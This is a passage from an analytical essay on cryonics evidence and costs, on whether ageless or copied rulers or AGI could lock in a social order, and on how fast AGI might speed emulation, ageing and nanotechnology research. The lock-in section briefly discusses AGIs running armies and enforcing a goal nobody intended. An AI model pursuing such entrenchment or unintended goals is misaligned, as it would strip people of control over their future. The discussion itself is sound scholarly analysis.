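Ordinary freezing tears cells apart as ice crystals grow. To avoid this, cryonics teams pump cryoprotectants, which work like antifreeze, through the blood vessels to replace much of the water. If the mixture cools fast enough, it turns into a glass-like solid without forming ice.

Until recently nobody had shown that adult brain tissue could work properly after this treatment. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) tried it on slices of mouse hippocampus about a third of a millimetre thick. They soaked the slices in increasingly strong cryoprotectant, cooled them to −196°C and stored them for up to a week.

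After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals to each other. The researchers stimulated one set of synapses in rapid bursts to see whether they would grow stronger, as they do when an animal learns. An hour later the response was 58 percent stronger than before in fresh slices and 38 percent stronger in vitrified ones. With seven or eight slices in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

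This is the best evidence so far that vitrification need not destroy the mechanisms of memory. It shows that the tissue could still record something new, but nobody tested whether the mouse's old memories had survived.

Whole brains were much harder because water leaves the brain faster than cryoprotectants enter it from the blood, which makes the brain shrink. When German and colleagues raised the concentration gradually, the brains fell to less than half their normal weight and no longer responded. Alternating a strong cryoprotectant solution with one containing none kept them at about 70 percent of normal weight, but only one attempt in three produced usable tissue. The researchers cut those brains into slices to test them, so they did not restore function in a whole brain or revive a mouse.

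A human brain would be harder still. It has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so it is about 13 times as wide. Because the time heat takes to spread through an object rises with the square of its width, a human brain would take roughly 180 times as long to cool or warm evenly by the same method, and slow warming gives ice more time to form. A stronger cryoprotectant prevented ice in brain slices even when they warmed slowly, but it was so toxic that the slices used less than half as much oxygen as fresh tissue.

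German and colleagues also caution that their work has limited implications for cryonics, because they used healthy mice and didn't model the damage that happens around death.

### Shrunken brains

Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine examined that problem in a 2026 study of rabbits and one man. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* (McKenzie, 2026) explains that a brain can lose half its weight during this kind of vitrification. Cryonicists take the shrinkage as a good sign, because it means the chemicals got in. But the shrinkage also squeezes the tissue so tightly that a microscope can't show where one neuron ends and the next begins.

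Fahy's team partly reversed the shrinkage in rabbit brains by diluting the cryoprotectant before fixing the tissue. The neurons looked more normal, but some burst when the researchers diluted it further. The team says it has since solved this problem but has not published the results.

The man was 73 and had terminal cancer. His brain had been short of oxygen for two days before his legal death, and another three hours passed before the team could pump in cryoprotectant. The researchers stored small samples in liquid nitrogen for four years. After rewarming, the samples showed no obvious ice damage, and partly rehydrated cells regained their general shapes.

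That is encouraging for such a badly injured brain, but the team examined the rehydrated samples only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the connections are traceable. The samples also came from only part of the brain. The veteran cryonicist Mike Darwin writes in *Decompacting Identity* that cryoprotectants still work poorly in patients and that large amounts of ice form.

### Chemical fixation

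The other approach starts with an aldehyde, such as glutaraldehyde, which bonds neighbouring proteins together and holds the tissue in place. Neuroscientists already fix brains this way before scanning them. The fixed brain can then take up cryoprotectant slowly without being crushed, and a technician cools it for storage.

In 2018 this method won a prize for preserving the connections of a whole pig brain. The prize required the complete pattern of connections to survive in a form that would last more than 100 years (Brain Preservation Foundation, *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*). The winning researcher, Aurelia Song, had by then co-founded the preservation company Nectome. Song (2026) writes in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* that a judge watched the work for three days, sealed the samples and chose random pieces to scan.

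That is strong evidence that the method can preserve structure. But Song began the procedure while the animal was alive and anaesthetised, which would be illegal with a person. Nectome then spent years adapting the method so a team could begin just after an assisted death.

The company reported the result in 2026. Its researchers stopped a pig's heart, flushed out the blood, pumped in fixative and then added cryoprotectant. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* reproduces the study's abstract, which gives a limit of about 14 minutes between the heart stopping and the start of the flush. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that brains looked clean when the team met this limit, but had clearly begun to break down when the flush started at close to 18 minutes.

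The exact limit is uncertain because the experiment used a small number of animals and was run by a company that sells preservation. Song also invited Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund to watch the procedure on a rat and choose random slices for scanning. After consulting several neuroscientists, Critch judged the connections traceable. This is weaker evidence than the 2018 review because it involved only one rat and Critch was deciding whether to recommend an investment.

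| | Vitrification alone | Fixation, then cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Main drawback | Severe shrinkage, and ice if the chemicals don't reach everywhere | Kills every cell by bonding its proteins together |
| Best result in animals | Mouse hippocampus that works again | Traceable connections throughout a pig brain |
| Storage temperature | Usually −196°C | About −35°C is possible |

Fixation preserves a record of the brain's connections better than vitrification does, and the evidence for it is stronger, but vitrification is more attractive to someone who wants the original cells to live again.

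### What happens after a delay

Both methods need open blood vessels. Some small vessels become blocked soon after the heart stops, and McKenzie (2025) notes that several studies link longer delays before preservation to worse results. Song began preserving the brain of a 46-year-old man about 90 minutes after he died of the nerve disease ALS. It was the best-preserved whole human brain she had seen, but some regions received no fluid at all, and a judge from the 2018 prize thought that even a good region could not be traced.

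Some brain structure can survive a longer delay. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, a case report from 2026, describes a woman who was autopsied 20 hours after her death. Pathologists soaked her brain in fixative for two weeks. They could still see synapses, though the tissue was full of small holes.

McKenzie and colleagues argue that damage like this may hide information without erasing it. If a neuron broke into pieces, researchers with a future microscope might be able to match the pieces by the mixture of proteins in each. This is possible, and researchers could test it in animals by labelling neurons before damaging them. Until they do, we know only that present methods stop working well after the 14-minute limit, and information-theoretic death may come much later.

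The limit still excludes most people from the best available method. Hardly anyone who has a fatal heart attack at home will have a surgical team waiting. Nectome plans to work with terminally ill volunteers in Oregon, where the law allows assisted death. Alzheimer's disease poses a different problem, because it kills neurons long before the patient dies.

### Patients, prices and storage

Igor Artyukhov, science director of the Russian company KrioRus, counts 740 preserved people worldwide, including 566 in the United States and 109 in Russia (Sputnik News, 2026). The total is nearly three times the 250 or so that Muehlhauser reported in 2017, although the two may have counted differently.

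Prices depend on the method and on how much of the body is preserved:

- Tomorrow Bio, a German company whose patients are stored in Switzerland, charges about €200,000, according to Williams (2026), in *Over 30 people paid 200 thousand euros each to be hibernated*.
- Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists $45,000 for fixing and keeping a brain, and $100,000 for a whole body.

Storage is technically simple. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ewiges Leben zum Preis eines Hauses* (2026) describes an Arizona building with dozens of steel cylinders, each almost three metres tall. They need no electricity but must be topped up with liquid nitrogen once a week. A power cut would therefore not thaw the patients inside, but they could thaw if the operator went bankrupt and the refills stopped.

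Cryonics organisations have run out of money before. Besides the two bankruptcies in Bostrom's history, the best-known case is a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, California, where nine bodies thawed in the 1970s after Robert Nelson's cryonics society ran out of money. Organisations now collect the cost of storage in advance. A $50,000 fund that earns 2 percent a year above inflation can pay $1,000 a year forever.

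Even small risks add up over a long wait. The median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey expected the first human emulation around 2125. If a storage organisation has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, a patient has a 37 percent chance of remaining preserved for a century, compared with 90 percent if the annual risk is 0.1 percent. Wars, new laws and lawsuits by relatives all contribute to that risk.

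Fixation offers some protection if a freezer fails, because a fixed brain would not rot within days. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports Nectome's estimate, based on chemical theory, that important molecules might degrade by as little as 0.1 percent in 6,000 years at −35°C. In the rat test, the company kept half the brain at 60°C for 12 hours, which Song equates to at least a week at room temperature, and the tissue still looked good. This result is reassuring about a short freezer failure, but it is little evidence about storage for 6,000 years.

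### Two ways to revive someone

The older idea is molecular repair, which Drexler proposed in the 1980s. Tiny machines, which nobody has yet built, would work out where each molecule belonged and move it back. They would also have to remove the cryoprotectant, cure whatever killed the patient and probably reverse ageing, or the patient would soon die.

Somebody would also have to design the repairs. If ice had pushed apart the two halves of a broken nerve fibre, for example, the machine would need a way to identify which two ends to join.

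The other route is to scan the brain and run it as an emulation. The original cells would not need to work again, so the scan could destroy them.

Fixation suits this second route. It leaves the tissue in the state that brain mappers prefer, and the chemical bonds that kill the cells don't prevent their connections from being mapped. To revive the same brain biologically, repair machines would have to undo those bonds throughout the tissue while keeping everything in place. McKenzie and colleagues call this well beyond current technology.

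The choice of method therefore depends partly on what the patient counts as survival. A patient who would be happy to wake up on a computer has good reason to choose fixation, but one who thinks a person can't outlive her body gains nothing from an emulation and might reasonably prefer vitrification, despite the weaker evidence that it preserves neural connections.

Tomorrow.bio cites a survey of 334 physicians as evidence that revival has a "relevant chance" of working. Physicians know a lot about death, but few have studied molecular machines or emulation, so their opinion is weak evidence. Bostrom's conjecture about technological maturity is a better argument, though it covers only repairs that are physically possible.

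### Whether anyone would do it

Even once revival is possible, somebody has to want to do it and pay for it. The newest patients would probably be revived first, since they would have living relatives and the least damage. Each revived group could then ask for the people they had known, until the revivals reached patients from the 1960s. With only 740 people in storage, a rich society could afford this even if each revival cost millions.

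But cryonics patients are legally dead, so in most places they have no right to be revived. An economy that could run human minds on computers could also copy living volunteers, and would not need workers whose skills were a century out of date. Revival would depend on affection, curiosity or an old contract. Somebody with bad intentions might also revive a patient, which is especially dangerous for an emulation.

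### Multiplying the steps

The table gives a pessimistic and an optimistic guess for each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The storage figures come from the two failure rates above, and the rest are illustrative.

| Step | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting structure holds memory and character | 50% | 80% |
| Preservation keeps enough of it | 10% | 80% |
| Storage lasts | 37% | 90% |
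| Revival becomes possible | 20% | 70% |
| Somebody does it | 50% | 80% |
| All five | 0.2% | 32% |

The results differ by a factor of about 170, though no single step differs by more than a factor of eight. If each preservation costs $100,000, the cost per person revived is about $54 million in the pessimistic column and $310,000 in the optimistic one. A sceptic and an enthusiast could both find their own numbers reasonable, so a confident estimate of the total, whether high or low, deserves suspicion.

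Patients can influence the quality of preservation more than any other step. The pessimistic figure of 10 percent might fit a sudden death with hours of delay, and the optimistic figure of 80 percent might fit a planned death followed immediately by fixation. Lowering only that number in the optimistic column from 80 to 10 percent cuts the final chance from 32 to 4 percent.

Multiplying these probabilities can also mislead. A civilisation able to revive anyone would probably be very good at working out what a damaged brain was originally like, so judging the second step by today's microscopes gives too low an estimate. The table also treats revival as all or nothing, but a patient might be revived with only half of her memories.

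### How much it would change

Even a small chance of revival could be worth a lot to an individual, because the alternative is burial or cremation. Someone who pays $100,000 for a 2 percent chance of a second life, and has no better use for the money, isn't obviously making a mistake. Cryonics might also make some people more patient about the arrival of AGI, if they expected to be preserved until then.

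The effect on civilisation is tiny by comparison. Around 60 million people die each year, so the 740 people in storage equal about six minutes of deaths. If 1 percent of dying people chose preservation, there would be 60 million patients after a century. Reviving them all would add less than 1 percent to a population of 8 billion, and most would need years of education before they could do skilled work.

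Reviving cryonics patients would require molecular repair or emulation, and either technology could transform the world even if no one had been preserved. Repair machines could treat living people, and companies could make emulations from volunteers. A society without cryonics could still develop both technologies, but it would lose the people it might have revived.

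## Whether undying or copied people could fix a social order in place

Cryonics would return a few people to a world that others had shaped. Someone who never aged could keep shaping the world for centuries, and someone with a thousand copies could hold every important office at once. Whether either could make a social order permanent depends on what has ended social orders in the past.

### Why past regimes changed

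Bryan Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime must solve the problem of succession to last. In a 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter on future totalitarianism for a book on global catastrophic risks, he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives the example of Khrushchev, who dismantled part of Stalin's system.

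A dictator's death rarely brings down the regime. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime survived through the following year in 87 percent of cases (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). This is compatible with Caplan's argument. The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties kept power after Stalin and Mao died, but their new leaders used that power differently. An ageless ruler might therefore do more to preserve a regime's values than its hold on power.

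Regimes also end when people inside them stop obeying. Svolik (2012) distinguishes between the threat a dictator faces from the masses and the threat from the elites who help him rule. The dictator needs armed people to hold off the masses, and those armed people may side with the elites.

The table shows which causes of change each technology would remove if it worked as its supporters hope.

| Cause of change | Ageless ruler | Copied ruler and guards | Molecular manufacturing | AGI |
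|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler grows old and dies | Removed | Removed | Removed only if it leads to a cure for ageing | Removed if an AGI governs |
| The successor has other aims | Postponed | Removed | Remains | Removed |
| Enforcers defect | Remains | Mostly removed | Remains | Removed if the AGI is loyal |
| Rivals invade | Remains | Remains | Removed if one country wins the race | Removed if one country wins the race |

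### The argument for lock-in through AGI

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to hot glass that people can still shape but that may soon cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this picture contentious, including its assumptions that society is easy to shape now and that people can shape its future values. Karnofsky had made a similar argument about digital people, relying on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. He later admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that the argument was "pretty hand-wavy".

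Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman then worked out the case in detail in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They define a feature of society as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. Society can still change in other ways. Their argument, which MacAskill restates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), rests on five premises:

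1. Computers can store a detailed statement of values, or a whole AGI, without losing any of it.
2. An AGI can apply those values to situations that their authors never imagined.
3. Developers can make enforcing those values the AGI's goal.
4. AGIs can run the police and the army, so the order does not depend on human obedience.
5. No outsider can overthrow the order, either because one power dominates the world or because AGIs enforce a treaty between the main powers.

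If all five hold, the order could last for millions of years.

The first premise is the most secure, because engineers already know how to correct errors in stored data. Suppose an AGI takes up 10 trillion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about 10 million errors in its first year. But if the operator keeps seven copies and once a year resets every bit to the value most copies hold, an error survives only if the same bit flips in at least four copies in the same year. If the copies fail independently, that would happen about once in 3 billion years.

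Storing a copy of an AGI would not by itself stop the working version from drifting as it learned. To prevent drift, MacAskill suggests reloading the stored original to check its successors. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

The third premise is the weakest, since developers in 2026 can't reliably give an AI exactly the goal they intend. But even if they fail, the future could still be fixed in place, because an AGI could store and enforce a goal that nobody wanted just as well as one they intended.

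A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If they have a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing it. Even if the chance stays at 10 percent per period, they have a 35 percent chance of keeping power for ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years.

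A ruler with these powers might still give them up or change his mind, but MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that some people would try to keep control, because rulers have often tried before. In the thirteenth century, for example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

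### A dictator who never ages

Now suppose a 60-year-old dictator stops ageing in a world without AGI. He still needs human guards.

Anders Sandberg tested a similar case with an informal statistical model of how age affects a political leader's chance of losing power. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, that authoritarian leaders who didn't age would rule only about four years longer than the average of around 12. He said that few dictators die of natural causes while in power, and that most lose power to the dangerous people around them.

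If an ageless dictator rules for 16 years on average and faces the same risk of losing power every year, that risk is 6.25 percent a year, and his chance of lasting 65 years is about 1.5 percent. Caplan guessed that an ageless Stalin would have had an 80 percent chance of still ruling in 2018, 65 years after his actual death, which implies an annual risk of only about 0.3 percent. Stalin's risk was probably well below average because he had already killed most of his rivals, but 80 percent still looks too high for a man who depended on other people to protect him.

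A few unusually secure dictators may matter more than the average. A participant in the forum discussion *Against immortality* asks what would happen if 2 percent of dictators found a way to hold a country for more than 1,000 years. Suppose 2 percent of new dictators face a 0.1 percent annual risk of losing power, the rest face a 6.25 percent risk, and another dictator always takes over. The secure ones would rule for 1,000 years on average, so after many centuries they would hold more than half of all dictatorships. Sandberg's data can't rule this out, because ageing has kept every past ruler from reigning that long.

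Ending ageing would also change the guards' incentives. A deputy of 50 can wait for a ruler of 75 to die. If the ruler will never die of old age, waiting gains the deputy nothing and a coup looks more attractive. But a ruler who controlled the supply of the treatment could withhold it from anyone he distrusted, and an ageless deputy would lose centuries of life if a plot failed. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

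An undying dictator can't fix a social order in place by himself, because his guards are people who might change sides. But he has time to wait for loyal machines to replace them, whereas a mortal ruler might die first.

### Copied guards

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and putting a copy of himself in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Stalin would have been a poor choice for most of those posts, because every copy would remember wanting to rule and would know that the original had many of his colleagues killed.

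Copying one devoted guard would work better. An operator could restart every copy from the same saved file each morning, leaving them no time to plot or grow disillusioned. When the guards needed a new skill, the operator could train one copy, test its loyalty and save the result. Emulations could do the job that Finnveden and colleagues give to AGI, because they too are minds stored as files.

Guards copied from one person would share a common weakness. A plotter who stole the file they were copied from could run it in private, try different appeals until one persuaded the copy, and then use that appeal on all the guards. With a million human guards, he would have to win over many different people.

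The ruler's beliefs might also change, but MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs, so a zealot could make himself certain of his religion forever. This should be easiest for digital people, though Hanson assumes nobody will understand emulated brains well enough to do it.

Copied guards are also a distant prospect. At 2026 prices, the chips for one guard would cost almost $1 million a day, and the guard would also need a robot body.

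### Cheap weapons and human watchers

Molecular manufacturing could help a ruler most against rival states, by letting him disarm them before they built arsenals of their own. Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger, because a totalitarian state with free neighbours has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind. A state that had conquered its rivals would have no free neighbours to fall behind.

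The factories could also make a camera for every room, but people would have to watch the footage. If each watcher can follow ten people during an eight-hour shift, watching a country of 100 million around the clock would take 30 million watchers, any of whom could join a conspiracy. Software that fell well short of AGI could do much of this work. If it handled 99 percent, 300,000 watchers would be enough, and the ruler could buy their loyalty more easily. He would still rely on people to judge the hard cases and make the arrests.

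Molecular manufacturing therefore supports only the fifth premise. Combined with an ageless ruler, it could make a dictatorship last a very long time, but the dictatorship's human enforcers would still be its weak point.

### Funerals and changed minds

A social order could also become rigid without a dictator if the same people stayed in charge of every university, company and party. The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth becomes accepted when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it.

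*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to research fields after 452 leading life scientists died while still active. It compared 3,076 small fields where those scientists had worked with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 percent, though that estimate is imprecise.

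Scientists from other fields accounted for the increase. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were especially likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used grants or journals to block these newcomers, who seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living star.

These results suggest that ageless professors would slow new approaches but not stop them. Even while a star scientist is alive, people who never worked with the star write most of the field's papers. The researchers warn against applying their findings to sciences organised differently, so the findings are an even poorer guide to politics.

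Survey research gives more reason for concern about public opinion. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used 183 questions from an American survey that the same people answered three times, about two years apart. If people change their minds for good, their second and third answers should resemble each other more than their first and third do. If they only waver around settled views, the time between surveys shouldn't affect how similar their answers are.

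Vaisey and Kiley ran this comparison on 536 sets of answers. Settled views fitted the answers better in 71 percent of the sets and lasting change did in 16 percent, while the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions, about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars, showed lasting change in every group surveyed.

Four years is a short time to look for changes of mind. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer-running surveys and finds that adults do change lastingly, but not by much. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* examines 610 questions from five countries and reaches a similar conclusion. Public events can still shift settled views, and an earlier analysis of the American data found that adults had changed their attitudes to gay rights.

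If most views settle by age 20, ending ageing would slow changes in public opinion. Suppose adult life normally lasts 60 years and the same number of people reach adulthood each year. People who reach adulthood from today onwards would normally make up half of all adults after 30 years and all of them after 60. If nobody died, they would make up only a third after 30 years and half after 60.

Low birth rates would make the effect stronger. If a country started with two generations of adults of equal size, and each woman had 1.15 children, as in Japan, all later generations combined would be less than 70 percent as large as the original two. The people alive when ageing ended would keep their majority for as long as nobody died. A treatment that kept their brains young might not make them more open to new ideas, since these surveys suggest that views settle long before old age.

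### A stake in the future, and term limits

One reply is that people who expect to live for centuries have more reason to care about what happens over that time. *No Country for Old Men* supports part of this. It uses data on dictators from 116 countries and finds that economic growth falls as a dictator's time horizon shortens. An ageless dictator might therefore invest more in his country. But MacAskill points out that such a dictator would also gain more from staying in power, and economic growth wouldn't necessarily make the country freer.

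Another participant in the *Against immortality* discussion expects life extension to arrive about one year at a time, which would let a society see the effects and adjust its rules. Sandberg suggests one such rule, a ban on holding the same job for more than a century.

Limits on time in office seem to work in democracies. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders still average about 55 because their institutions keep replacing them. Term limits could also rotate ageless professors and chief executives, as long as courts enforced them, but they would do less to change an ageless electorate, because voters don't serve terms.

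Rulers can also remove term limits. *Render unto Caesar just a little bit longer* uses records of political leaders from 1875 to 2015 and finds that presidents with authoritarian aims stay in office more than 40 percent longer when they remove these limits. China abolished its two-term limit for presidents in 2018, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin could stay in office until 2036. In September 2025 an open microphone in Beijing picked up Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150, though their conversation is no evidence that anyone will live that long.

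## What AGI would do for the other technologies, and how fast

AGI might help develop treatments that let people live to 150 sooner, and might also speed up research on emulation, molecular manufacturing and the revival of cryonics patients. But an AGI can't make a cell grow faster or a trial patient age sooner, so the gain in each field depends on how much of the work is thinking rather than waiting for experiments to run.

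### Which technologies help each other

Cryonics is the only one of the five technologies that can't work without one of the others, because reviving a patient requires either molecular repair or emulation. The other links in the table would save time or money but aren't essential.

| Technology | What it could give the others | What it could gain from them |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Designs, data analysis and automated research for all four | Cheaper computers from molecular manufacturing |
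| Molecular manufacturing | Denser computers, finer scanning tools, machines that repair cells | Design work by AGI or emulated engineers |
| Whole-brain emulation | Copied researchers, and one way to revive cryonics patients | Neuron-tracing software, better scanners, cheaper computers |
| Ageing treatments | Longer careers for researchers | Drug designs from AGI, cell repair from molecular machines |
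| Cryonics | Ways to preserve a whole brain for scanning | Everything that revival requires |

AGI could help with nanotechnology, whole-brain emulation, biological immortality and cryonics, but doesn't require any of them. It could also design a molecular factory that makes better computers, which could then run more AGI. That loop can't start until somebody has built the factory, but AI developers can keep buying ordinary chips in the meantime.

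### A century of progress in ten years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in their 2025 paper for Forethought, argue that AI will probably deliver a century of technological progress in a decade. They use the research equation with λ at 0.75 and φ at −1.4, so researchers partly duplicate each other's work and discoveries get harder. They then work out how much more research effort this would take:

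1. Research effort normally grows by about 4 percent a year, which in their model improves technology by 1.25 percent a year. After a century, technology is about 3.5 times as advanced.
2. Doing the same in ten years means improving technology by 12.5 percent a year.
3. Because of duplication, progress becomes ten times as fast only if research effort rises 21.5 times.
4. Discoveries then get harder ten times as quickly, so effort must keep growing by 40 percent a year, or 29 times over the decade.
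5. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a rise of roughly 600 times.

Effort would not jump 21.5 times overnight. If it grew steadily instead, they calculate that it would have to double every year, a thousandfold rise over the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with two scenarios for the ten years after AI systems can collectively match the world's human researchers.

| Yearly growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
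|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training AI | None | 2 times |
| Efficiency of AI software | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running AI | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort after ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

In the conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. Research effort still rises far more than a thousandfold, enough for about 300 years of progress. The aggressive scenario includes the feedback loop, which they give a roughly even chance.

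AI researchers as a group have been less confident that the change would be quick. The median respondent in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80 percent chance within 30 years.

### Experiments and equipment

Research also takes laboratories, instruments and people to run them. Forethought allows for this by raising the thousandfold requirement to ten thousand, which is still only a thousandth of the growth in the conservative scenario. (The paper's text gives ten billion for that scenario, but its own yearly figures multiply to ten million.)

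The extra factor of ten comes from research budgets, about 70 percent of which pay for labour. If thinking accounts for 70 percent of research effort and physical inputs for 30 percent, and physical inputs never grow, thinking has to increase about 7,400-fold.

That calculation assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Jones and Tonetti assume far less substitution between tasks across the economy, with a σ of 0.3. If research worked the same way and laboratories did not grow, even infinite thinking would raise research effort by only 70 percent. Making a century of progress in a decade therefore depends heavily on building more laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect firms to do this by moving people into experimental work and later replacing them with robots.

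The economist Philip Trammell raised a different problem: some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a model where each tenfold rise in research effort adds the same amount to the speed of progress. With ten million times the effort, progress is about 13 times as fast as today, but only at the end of the decade. The average over the decade is about seven times today's speed, which gives 70 years of progress in ten, without accounting for discoveries getting harder. They concede that the case is then less clear.

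Software can sometimes replace experiments. Forethought estimates that laboratories would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. However, AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without explaining everything the protein does. AGI could also reanalyse old data and spend the equivalent of thousands of years planning one experiment.

Several decades of progress in ten years therefore seems easier to defend than a century's worth. Either figure would be an average across all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a century's worth could happen even if medicine made no progress, as long as fields like mathematics and computing moved fast enough. So we can't infer from their argument how soon AGI would deliver any particular technology.

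### Emulation: at least six months

An AGI could quickly trace neurons through images, write the emulation software and plan the experiments. The remaining work is mostly physical, and much of it has to be done one step after another.

| Step | Time | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change with use | 3–12 months | Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature, and researchers need two to four batches |
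| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 months | Every failed attempt costs weeks |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Technicians must fix, expand, stain and image the tissue |

These times total 7 to 20 months. If simulations replaced most of the neuron experiments and nothing went wrong, six months might be enough, but over a year is more plausible.

Money would shorten only some of this process. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 fast expansion microscopes, which would cost $11 billion to $16 billion. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year, so somebody would have to build a new industry while the neurons were growing.

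Testing could also take longer than the table allows. An emulated mouse might behave normally for a day but start behaving abnormally after three months, and researchers could find this out only by comparing it with real mice three months older. They might also want to test the process on a monkey before destroying a human brain. Schons, whose dates assume no AGI, calls for industrialising the whole process because the work is now scattered across separate academic laboratories.

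### Ageing: how long a trial would take

Amodei's timetable for longer lives depends partly on faster clinical trials. Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies to his suggestion that trials could take a single year. A better drug doesn't speed up recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, satisfying unclear regulations or shipping vials that must stay cold.

Biology also limits how fast a drug against ageing can be tested. Suppose researchers recruit people aged 78, whose risk of death is 6.4 percent a year, and give half of them the drug and half a placebo. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in deaths at the usual level of statistical significance.

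| Length of trial | Drug that halves the speed of ageing | Drug that makes people eight years younger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 510,000 | About 720 |
| 3 years | About 18,000 | About 230 |
| 5 years | About 3,900 | About 130 |

A one-year trial could therefore show that a strong rejuvenation treatment works, but would be far too short to test a drug that only slows ageing. Even the rejuvenation trial would show only that fewer people died that year, and it would take 70 years to confirm that the risk of death stays flat for that long.

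A reliable blood test for ageing would help a great deal. The Scientist's *The Translatability Gap* reports that experts at a medical conference named the lack of accepted measures of healthy life as one of the main bottlenecks. An AGI could look for such a test in blood that volunteers gave decades ago, since records already show which of them died. But a test that predicts death in untreated people might mislead in treated ones, because a drug could improve the result without extending life. Researchers would still need at least one long trial to rule that out.

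AI also needs data from people to design good drugs, according to an extract from the Asimov Press essay posted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2026). Much of this data has to come from small early trials, so slow trials hold back the AI as well. The extract adds that companies have avoided chronic diseases such as osteoporosis, even where good animal models exist, because the trials are so large and expensive. Trials of drugs for ageing would be an extreme case of the same problem.

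AGI would probably save more money than time in drug development. About 13 percent of drugs that enter human trials now win approval. If better designs raised that to 50 percent, a company would need to test about two candidates for each success instead of eight. This would save little time, because the company could already have tested all eight at once, and each trial would take as long as before. The lower cost would still help, since the cost of developing a drug roughly doubles every nine years, according to OpenAI.

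### Molecular manufacturing: generations of tools

Drexler doesn't say how many generations of machines it would take to get from today's designed proteins to a molecular factory, but the stiffness required gives a rough estimate. A precise arm has to be about 2,400 times as stiff as his proposed protein printer. Engineers would need about four generations if each could build a successor ten times as stiff, or about seven if each successor were only three times as stiff.

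AGI might cut the design time for each generation to days. If building and testing each generation still took six months, engineers would have a stiff arm in two to three and a half years. At two years per generation, they would need 8 to 14 years. These times are guesses, since nobody has built even the protein printer, and they exclude the time needed to replace the water with conveyors and assemble a factory.

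Once an arm could make another arm, copying would be comparatively quick. It would take about 54 doublings to get from one arm to the 14 million billion needed to make a kilogram an hour. At one doubling a day, that would take less than two months.

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that existing software can easily model the machinery. If he is right, AGI could replace more experiments with simulations in nanotechnology than in medicine, because a stiff part in a vacuum is much simpler than a human body. But calculations failed to predict which bond would break in the Ottawa experiments, so engineers would still have to test each new reaction.

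Those tests take far less time than waiting for patients to age, and thousands of microscopes could run them at once. AGI would therefore probably speed up molecular manufacturing more than ageing research, provided that physics allows a general-purpose factory.

### Cryonics: a shorter wait

AGI would help cryonics patients mainly by bringing emulation or molecular repair closer, so patients would face the delays in those fields too. If storage has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, cutting the wait from a century to 20 years would raise a patient's chance of staying preserved from 37 to 82 percent.

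### Drexler's ranking

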